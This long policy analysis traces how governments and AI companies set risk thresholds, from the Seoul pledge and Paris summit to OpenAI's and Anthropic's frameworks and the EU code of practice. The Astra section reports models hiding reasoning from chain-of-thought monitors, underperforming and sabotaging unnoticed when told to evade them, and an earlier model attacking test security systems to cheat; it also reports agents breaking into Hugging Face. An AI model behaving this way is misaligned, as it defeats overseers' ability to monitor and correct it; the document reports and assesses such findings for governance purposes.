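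None of the three test topics concerned weapons or escape from human control. In San Francisco, the United States announced separate, domestic work on those dangers. A new taskforce of American defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies would test models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Part of its purpose was to keep America ahead in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology.

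### The network's statement on risk assessment

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes mentioned thresholds in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which members issued at the San Francisco meeting. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Under "actionable", they wrote that an assessor might estimate risk against criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds". They added that governments or companies could define their tolerance for risk in advance and illustrate it with scenarios that would reach the limit. The members did not suggest any specific thresholds.

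The network's members traced their work to several texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Statement of Intent and the companies' promises about thresholds in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They did not cite the ministers' statement, which contained their governments' own promise about thresholds.

Each member would also "retain flexibility" in how it assessed risks and weighed them against benefits. The members promised to build a shared scientific basis for risk assessment, which might have let two countries agree on how dangerous a model was. But one could still have accepted the danger while the other did not, and a shared threshold is meant to settle that disagreement.

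Setting thresholds was therefore never really part of the network's remit. Its members could have added it, since all ten had signed the pledge, but neither their founding text nor their first joint statement required it.

### Thresholds on the Paris programme

France and India, which had both signed the Seoul pledge, co-chaired the Paris summit. The organisers divided preparations into tracks on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust track included a working group on safety.

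A separate group on governance met for seven months before the summit. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French official, chaired it. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a group that looked for points of consensus and mapped the field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, rather than drafting thresholds. Safety frameworks were one item on the map.

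The pledge came up on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, at a two-hour official side event that Britain's institute and the OECD ran at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The hosts, who describe the event in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the ministers' "ambition to identify thresholds" as part of the background. One panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", although governments had hoped to have proposals ready by that week.

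Only two of the nine speakers on the two panels worked for signatories: Jade Leung for Britain and Jan Brauner for the EU's AI Office. The others included staff from Google DeepMind and Meta, a nuclear safety official and an aerospace engineer. No minister was on the programme.

According to the OECD's account of the discussion, another objection to borrowing nuclear or aviation limits was that a general-purpose system has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Several speakers said it was difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capabilities. They saw some consensus in the companies' frameworks, most of which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. They also warned that people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same dangers, and that a precise probability can hide a judgement about how safe is safe enough.

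The organisers still had open questions about how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build consensus and what to do when a system crosses one. They invited anyone working on these questions to write to a special mailbox at Britain's technology ministry, so Britain had evidently not dropped the subject. But they also wrote that the Paris discussions had "started this urgent process" of involving governments, companies and the public, a process that should already have been producing drafts under the Seoul pledge.

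The session could hardly have changed the summit's outcome. On the same day, officials in Brussels sent EU governments the text that leaders were to adopt, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They noted one minor change to the title.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

The leaders' text was mostly about access to AI and its benefits. In the official copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promised to bridge digital divides and advance the UN's development goals, with an emphasis on open AI models. Other priorities included jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. In a short passage on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention thresholds, report on the ministers'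 plan or set a new date for it.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China, which had stayed out of the Seoul agreements. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had signed in Seoul, refused. Their institutes had done the most joint testing, and one of the two governments chaired the network.

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, spoke at the summit on 11 February, three weeks after the new administration took office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments pressuring American technology companies. He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. The speech is the best public guide to the American refusal, and it left little room for a plan to define when AI becomes dangerous.

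Britain gave a different reason for not signing the declaration. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civil uses of AI. The organisers said this followed the practice of earlier summits. But the Seoul ministers had followed the same practice and still written about terrorists and chemical weapons. The British complaint was therefore fair, and a threshold for such weapons would have been a good way to address it. However, Twycross did not mention the pledge, and Britain had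 published no threshold that the drafters could have used.

### Critics and defenders of the summit

The AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul commitments and instead "ignored them entirely". It reported that the organisers had moved the International AI Safety Report to a side event while company executives took the main stage, and that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for the French president, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

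Stuart Russell, another co-chair of the OECD's expert group, told Transformer that the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency because AI was advancing fast. He expected human-level AI by 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

Transformer's "entirely" is slightly too strong, since the summit's official programme included a session on thresholds, but it fairly describes what the leaders themselves did. The complaint about the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence about the pledge, because Bengio's team was responsible for collecting evidence for policymakers, while governments were responsible for choosing limits. A place on the main stage would have drawn more attention to the science but would not have produced a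 threshold.

The organisers had a reasonable case for the broader agenda. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they worked with more than 700 people and organisations and consulted another 800 companies and civil society groups. People around the world had told them that they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. People from more than 100 countries came to Paris, whereas 28 countries had signed at Bletchley. A summit about weapons tests in a handful of rich countries has little to offer a country with few computers and no AI companies, for which access to the technology may be more pressing.

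It is also not obvious that a smaller meeting would have made more progress on thresholds. A threshold that only the Bletchley countries accept does not cover other countries' companies or users. Bringing in more governments, and especially getting China to sign the same text as France and India, had some value for any future agreement on limits.

The Paris organisers could have kept a broad agenda and still addressed the thresholds. The Seoul ministers also wrote at length about innovation and inclusion, and they still included the pledge. One sentence in the Paris statement could have extended the deadline or named a lead country without taking anything away from jobs or development. The case for a wider summit explains why safety received less time, but not why the leaders said nothing about the pledge, which both hosts had made, though most of the governments present had not.

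### The pledge against the four tests

Judging by the record, governments did not meet the first test, which was to write threshold proposals. The ministers' statement does not count as a proposal, although it named two dangerous capabilities and called the risks severe. If it did, governments would have kept their promise by making it, and the ministers clearly thought that there was more to define. The compute figures in American and European rules do not count either, because they predate Seoul and do not name a level of risk.

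The second test is whether governments put forward their proposals by the Paris summit. No government had brought one to the side event on 7 February, though the event did give people a chance to consider the subject, which was part of what the ministers had hoped for.

Governments had no proposals to share, so they failed the third test as well. The network's joint statement came closest, but only ten of the pledge's 28 signatories backed it. Those ten agreed on how to carry out a risk assessment and left each member to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

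The fourth test is whether a threshold is specific enough that a model could fail it. This test can be applied only to the Seoul wording, because nobody had publicly defined "meaningfully assist" more precisely by February 2025.

Governments did better on collaboration. The OECD's survey, its consultation and the Paris session all involved companies, academics and civil society, as the ministers had promised. This preparation was useful and would have looked like good progress for a first year, but the ministers had set themselves a nine-month deadline.

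### The network turns to measurement

The British institute dropped "safety" from its name on 14 February 2025, three days after the summit ended, and became the AI Security Institute. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped the word, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers and officials presented it as a way to build public trust so that more people would use AI.

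The members later agreed on several principles for evaluations, such as setting clear objectives, stating uncertainty and letting others repeat the work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled by February 2026. One was whether evaluators should use a risk model, and some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. This is true of a school-style quiz for chatbots, but a severe-risk threshold is hard to justify without some account of the harm.

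The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark, often with another AI model as the marker. Much of the advice would help anyone who had to enforce a threshold:

- Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, and check that the test measures it.
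- They should mark every model's answers in the same way. They may need to give models different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another is able to do.
- They should make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, or they may underestimate them.
- They should check whether a model saw the questions in training, and whether the test has become too easy to tell the best models apart.
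- They should compare automated marks with human judgements on a sample of answers.

This advice addresses a problem from the first joint test in 2024, when small differences in method changed the results. Countries that follow it should get more comparable scores, which a shared threshold would require.

But the members' guidance left out most of what had worried the Seoul ministers. It does not cover human uplift studies, which provide the best evidence that a model can "meaningfully assist" an attacker. It also omits propensity tests, which would show whether a model tends to deceive people or evade oversight, as well as tests of AI agents and of how well safeguards resist attack. The members pointed readers to other guidance on several of these subjects.

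The institutes also put the interpretation of results outside the document's scope. They recommend comparing a model's score with human performance, so that readers know whether a score of 10% is good or bad. An evaluator following this advice can report that a model beats most biology graduates on a test, but the document gives no guidance on whether that makes the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. In November 2024 the institutes had at least written that governments or companies could define their tolerance for risk in advance.

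Individual members have since come closer to addressing thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French paper on what to test when money and time are short. The French paper recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform and working out which results would change it. An evaluator who did this for a chemical weapons test would have to choose a score at which someone must act, which would be a capability threshold.

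A Canadian paper favours openness in what evaluators publish but recommends withholding dangerous details, such as datasets on weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. Keeping these details back makes it harder for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold, and the experts in the OECD survey had wanted outside verification most. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, its members discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, and they plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

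## Company safety frameworks as the working thresholds

The network's institutes can now tell a government how well a model does on a weapons test, but they don't say what score is too high. A company has to decide that when it has a new model to release. In August 2026 OpenAI held back work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have crossed a limit that OpenAI itself had written. Companies have therefore done at least part of the work that ministers planned in Seoul. It matters how many companies have set limits, what those limits contain, and whether a limit that a company can rewrite serves the same purpose as one that governments set.

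### Who had a framework in time for Paris

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. After the deadline, a civil society tracker found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology.

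METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps its own list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It names ten of the 16 as having published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. The list is undated, but it still includes OpenAI's original framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so it describes the position around the time of the summit or soon after.

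The ITU's counts of ten and six match the tracker's totals. The six companies without a published framework are probably the same in both counts, although the ITU does not name them. Three firms that joined the commitments after Seoul (01.AI, Minimax and NVIDIA) had not published a framework either.

Some companies had done little to get on the list. xAI had published a draft. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and cited a framework from December 2023, five months older than the promise it was meant to fulfil. OpenAI said it was working on a new version with refined risk thresholds, and released it about nine weeks after the summit.

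METR says it does not endorse the documents it lists. Its further reading includes a Federation of American Scientists article on the frameworks' shortcomings, such as vague thresholds and safeguards that are not cautious enough.

Around the time of the Paris deadline, when the companies' promise was voluntary, ten of 16 companies had produced a framework, while none of the 28 signatories of the Seoul pledge had produced a proposal. The number of companies with a framework has probably risen since, because the EU and California now expect one from the largest developers. The newer number is a weaker guide to whether companies kept their word in Seoul, since a company may publish a framework only to comply with the law.

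### OpenAI's limits for weapons and hacking

OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, when it judged Astra in September 2026. The framework covers only "severe harm". Unlike the Seoul ministers, who never gave a figure, OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

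OpenAI's framework defines two levels of capability. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can go through the whole process of making a biological threat, with connected equipment and no human |
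| Cyberattacks | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. For cyber, also guard against the model acting on its own before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

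OpenAI's High level for weapons is close to the ministers' example of a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors". OpenAI kept the vague word "meaningful" but specified who gets the help and what to compare it with, both of which the ministers had left open. The comparison is with the tools of 2021, and fixing the date is a good idea. If testers compared each new model with whatever was on the internet at the time, they would be comparing it with other AI models, and every model might look harmless next to the last one.

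Testers could still disagree about how much help is meaningful. OpenAI's most exact threshold is for AI that improves AI, its third tracked area, and it is easier to check than anything in the weapons or cyber definitions. A model is Critical in this area if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

OpenAI's framework is weaker on the ministers' other example, a model that escapes human oversight. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. In 2025 it decided that the risks of models acting alone for long periods, or copying themselves and resisting shutdown, were not well enough understood to meet these criteria. It listed them as "research categories", along with deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining of safeguards, and set no High or Critical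 level for any of them. A discovery in one of these categories can oblige OpenAI to strengthen its case that a model is safe, but only if the model is already High or Critical in another category.

This is sensible, because a threshold that nobody can test is not much use. But it means the best-known company framework had full thresholds for only one of the two dangers ministers named in Seoul.

### How a test score becomes a decision

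OpenAI describes a fairly detailed procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software they have. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold.
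2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory studies.
3. If the model has crossed, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

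OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to do it. The government institutes published much the same advice more than a year later.

The group's decision is a "holistic judgment", and test scores only inform it. Outsiders have no vote at any stage. OpenAI works with independent evaluators when it thinks deeper testing of a release is warranted and feasible, and may redact the results it publishes.

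### One model, different limits

Suppose a model can coach a biology graduate through making a known toxin far better than anything available in 2021, but a specialist would still do the work better. OpenAI would rate the model High and could not release it without safeguards against misuse. A developer that set its threshold at the level of a human expert, as Raman and colleagues understood Anthropic to do in early 2025, could decide that the same model fell below it. If Mistral AI or Zhipu AI had trained the model at that time, no published threshold would have applied.

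OpenAI has more than one threshold for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The financial threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is at least a hundred times higher. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers models that manipulate people or escape control, and it sets tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

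The capability limits are nearly identical despite the different definitions of harm. The middle tier for biological weapons repeats the High definition, and the top tier for cyber repeats the Critical one. This is odd if the limits follow from a judgement about how much harm is too much, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, because a company that worked back from 50 deaths should usually set a stricter limit than one that worked back from thousands. Perhaps the same ability is dangerous at both scales, so that a model able to help a novice kill 50 people could also help the novice kill 5,000, or perhaps OpenAI chose the capabilities first. Either way, a reader cannot use the capability limits to work out how much risk OpenAI is willing to accept.

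### Changing the limits

The first version of OpenAI's framework, written in 2023, scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. The two Seoul promises made a similar distinction, since governments were to define risk before safeguards and companies were to define it afterwards. Under the framework, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

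In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part. It also replaced the score after safeguards with a judgement of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas before it would not have released anything above medium risk. Experts on AI safety and security disagreed about the change, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all.

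Fortune's comparison makes the change look larger than it was. "Medium" was a score for a model with its safeguards in place, while the new High and Critical levels describe what a model can do without them. Under either version, OpenAI could have released a model that was highly dangerous without safeguards if the safeguards were good enough. But outsiders could once ask what a model scored after safeguards, which was a plainer question than the one they have to ask now, whether OpenAI thinks its safeguards are sufficient.

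The clause about rivals is a more serious weakness because it lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

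These conditions would prevent some of the damage. If two companies both followed the clause honestly, neither could undercut the other. But a third company with very poor safeguards would lower the minimum for both, because each would only have to do better than the third. OpenAI measures a model's abilities against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but the clause lets it measure its safeguards against whatever its worst competitor is doing.

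OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through rules on how people use its products. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In Seoul, Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold, and that promise had no exception for competition. A company can reasonably argue that stopping alone achieves little if a less careful rival carries on.

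Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, putting off the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its cybersecurity and alignment work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced a trial rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Judging by his explanation, no threshold had required it either, so the delay was voluntary.

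### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, its tests of Astra, then unreleased, gave much stronger results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It isolated its test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began to monitor all work in which Astra acted as an agent. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standards.

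OpenAI was also worried because, that summer, agents running on another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August.

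Under the new controls, software checked every token, or fragment of text, that a model produced in the riskiest work and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standards by 18 August, but a significant number of tasks had not yet met them.

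On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with far less output, and it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped from the browser to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

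This is strong evidence, but the definition requires unknown flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few. Another evaluator with the same results might have kept Astra at High. OpenAI took the more cautious view, which counts in its favour. Someone has to interpret words like "many" in a threshold, and here it was the company that wanted to sell the model.

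The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and account checks provided further protection. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

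OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The company at first limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

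OpenAI answered that these were artificial tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. This is a fair point, but a clean result is harder to trust when the model is better at hiding its reasoning. Astra's perfect record on the cheating test is reassuring if the model behaves that way everywhere, and less so if it could tell that it was being tested. If testers find that a model can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's own framework calls for a safety case that holds up against that ability. For Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on alignment and used monitoring as a second layer.

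Two months later OpenAI released another Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers. The company relied on limiting who could use the model, because finding flaws was the product's whole purpose.

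### Whether OpenAI followed its own rules

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model but required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, both during development and at release. OpenAI said that Astra had these safeguards. OpenAI did not rely on the clause about rivals when it announced its decision on 1 September.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI complied in August. Its rule at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not declare Astra Critical until 1 September, so the rule arguably did not apply before then. But OpenAI says in its governance document that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it could not rule this out for Astra from 7 August. By that practice, the halt should have begun that day.

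OpenAI could reply that its new security controls were the Critical standard, and that only work which met them continued. The rule requires the company to specify the standard, but not to publish it. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but a weaker one for the previous month, when OpenAI was still defining and introducing the controls and some training continued at a smaller scale. Slowing down was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI did not halt in the ordinary sense.

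In 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level of danger. On 18 August 2026 it said that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the old text, and its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update. The company reached the Critical level before it had rewritten the rules for that level, and no outside body could have required it to wait.

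### The case for letting companies set thresholds

The companies' defenders can say that the frameworks do much of what ministers asked for. Ministers wanted to identify the capabilities that would make a model severely dangerous without safeguards, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels do this for weapons and cyberattacks in more detail than any government had by the Paris summit. The companies also covered cyberattacks, which ministers had left out of their examples.

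Developers are also in the best position to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. A proper test needs a version of the model that does not refuse, and sometimes a version from halfway through training. Governments can test these versions only if the developer provides them, voluntarily or because the law requires it. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a formal decision in 25 days, and introduced new controls while it was still gathering evidence. Twenty-seven countries and the EU would probably have taken longer to reach a joint decision.

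Companies' rules seem to be becoming more alike without help from governments. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track draw partly on Meta's framework, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's policy. Speakers at the OECD's session in Paris had already noticed some overlap. If companies continue to borrow from each other, governments could save a lot of work by adopting the common parts later.

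This argument's weakness is that it mostly shows companies should do the testing. Being able to measure a risk does not give a company the right to decide how much of it other people should bear. Aircraft engine regulators, for example, do not build engines and rely heavily on manufacturers' data, but they still decide how often an engine may fail.

### The case against

The companies' record since 2025 is the best argument against leaving them to set the thresholds. OpenAI removed a category and a scoring system, and began another rewrite in the same month that a model approached its highest level. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Each change may have been defensible, since frameworks have to change as researchers learn more and a threshold set in 2023 would now be outdated. But a company that revises its limits just as its products approach them loses most of the benefit of setting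 them in advance, because nobody can tell whether it was responding to better evidence or avoiding a restriction.

Governments can also rewrite their rules, and some have done so quickly. President Biden's compute threshold lasted about 15 months. But a government usually has to change a rule for every company at once, and people outside the industry can object. A company can change its own rule while keeping the same product plans, and competitors may then feel free to follow.

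Companies also have a financial interest in how the thresholds are set and applied. Karpf (2026) made a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for the industry to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questions whether the industry should therefore regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of a possible $30 trillion market. His argument applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest executive in that position would still find it costly to decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

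Companies cannot get some of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and wants to work with American national security officials on this. Governments also know more than companies about would-be attackers.

Experts in the OECD's survey did not want either companies or governments to set thresholds alone. The company frameworks are useful as drafts because they name dangerous capabilities and describe how to test for them, and in August 2026 one helped slow down a powerful model. They are weaker as limits because each binds only the company that wrote it, and only while that company agrees.

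By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most involved, were calling for measures beyond their own rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for legislation. According to La Nación, one of them would let regulators block the training or release of a model that had passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Under such a law, Anthropic could still dispute whether its model had passed a threshold, but it could no longer change the consequences.

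## Thresholds in the EU code and in American law

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write their own thresholds for severe harm. In June 2026 President Trump told an intelligence agency to set a capability threshold itself, but the threshold is secret and developers do not have to take part.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and part of it applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, when that harm comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Like the Bletchley Park description of frontier AI, the definition depends on what the best models of the day can do.

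According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below that figure if its abilities or impact are equivalent. This compute threshold is the kind of first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommended. A developer whose model exceeds it has to examine the model, but exceeding it does not mean the model is too dangerous to sell.

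Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not specify how much risk is too much.

The Commission asked independent experts to work out the details in a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Under European Commission (2025) guidance, developers can rely on the code's Safety and Security chapter to comply with the rules on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

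Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One of them, Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler.

### How a company reaches a decision under the code

The drafters named four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, or significantly increases the harm they could do.
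- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Only the first two correspond to the examples ministers gave in Seoul. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or harm to democratic processes.

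A signatory then takes these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far.
2. It develops scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and tests the model with methods such as red-teaming and human uplift studies.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A number is not required, and a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.
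4. It compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get round the safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and start the assessment again.
6. It gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report justifying its decision by the time the model goes on sale. It may redact the report only where national security law requires this.

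This process combines the two kinds of threshold from Seoul. A tier works much like the severe-risk threshold that governments had promised, because it mainly describes what a model can do, and a model that reaches it needs particular safeguards. The decision in the fifth step applies the companies' own Seoul threshold. In its report, a company must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

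The code requires the tiers for the four named risks to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Astra has already reached the top cyber tier in the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. Unless OpenAI has added a higher tier, it no longer has the required unreached tier for cyber risk.

### Where the code is exact and where it is not

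Some of the code's requirements are very precise. Companies must protect their model weights against, among others, outside criminals with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

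The drafters gave no comparable figure for the risk a company may accept. They did not say how many expected deaths are too many, or how much help to a novice counts as "significantly lowering the barriers". The code requires the kind of risk modelling that Koessler and colleagues recommended, but it lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Defenders of the code can say that a company still loses much of its freedom. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it in advance, so they cannot quietly adjust it when a product is ready. A company that changes its framework must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It must also check whether it has followed its own rules at least once a year after releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both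 weakened parts of their frameworks, and under the code they would have to explain such changes to a regulator as well as to the public.

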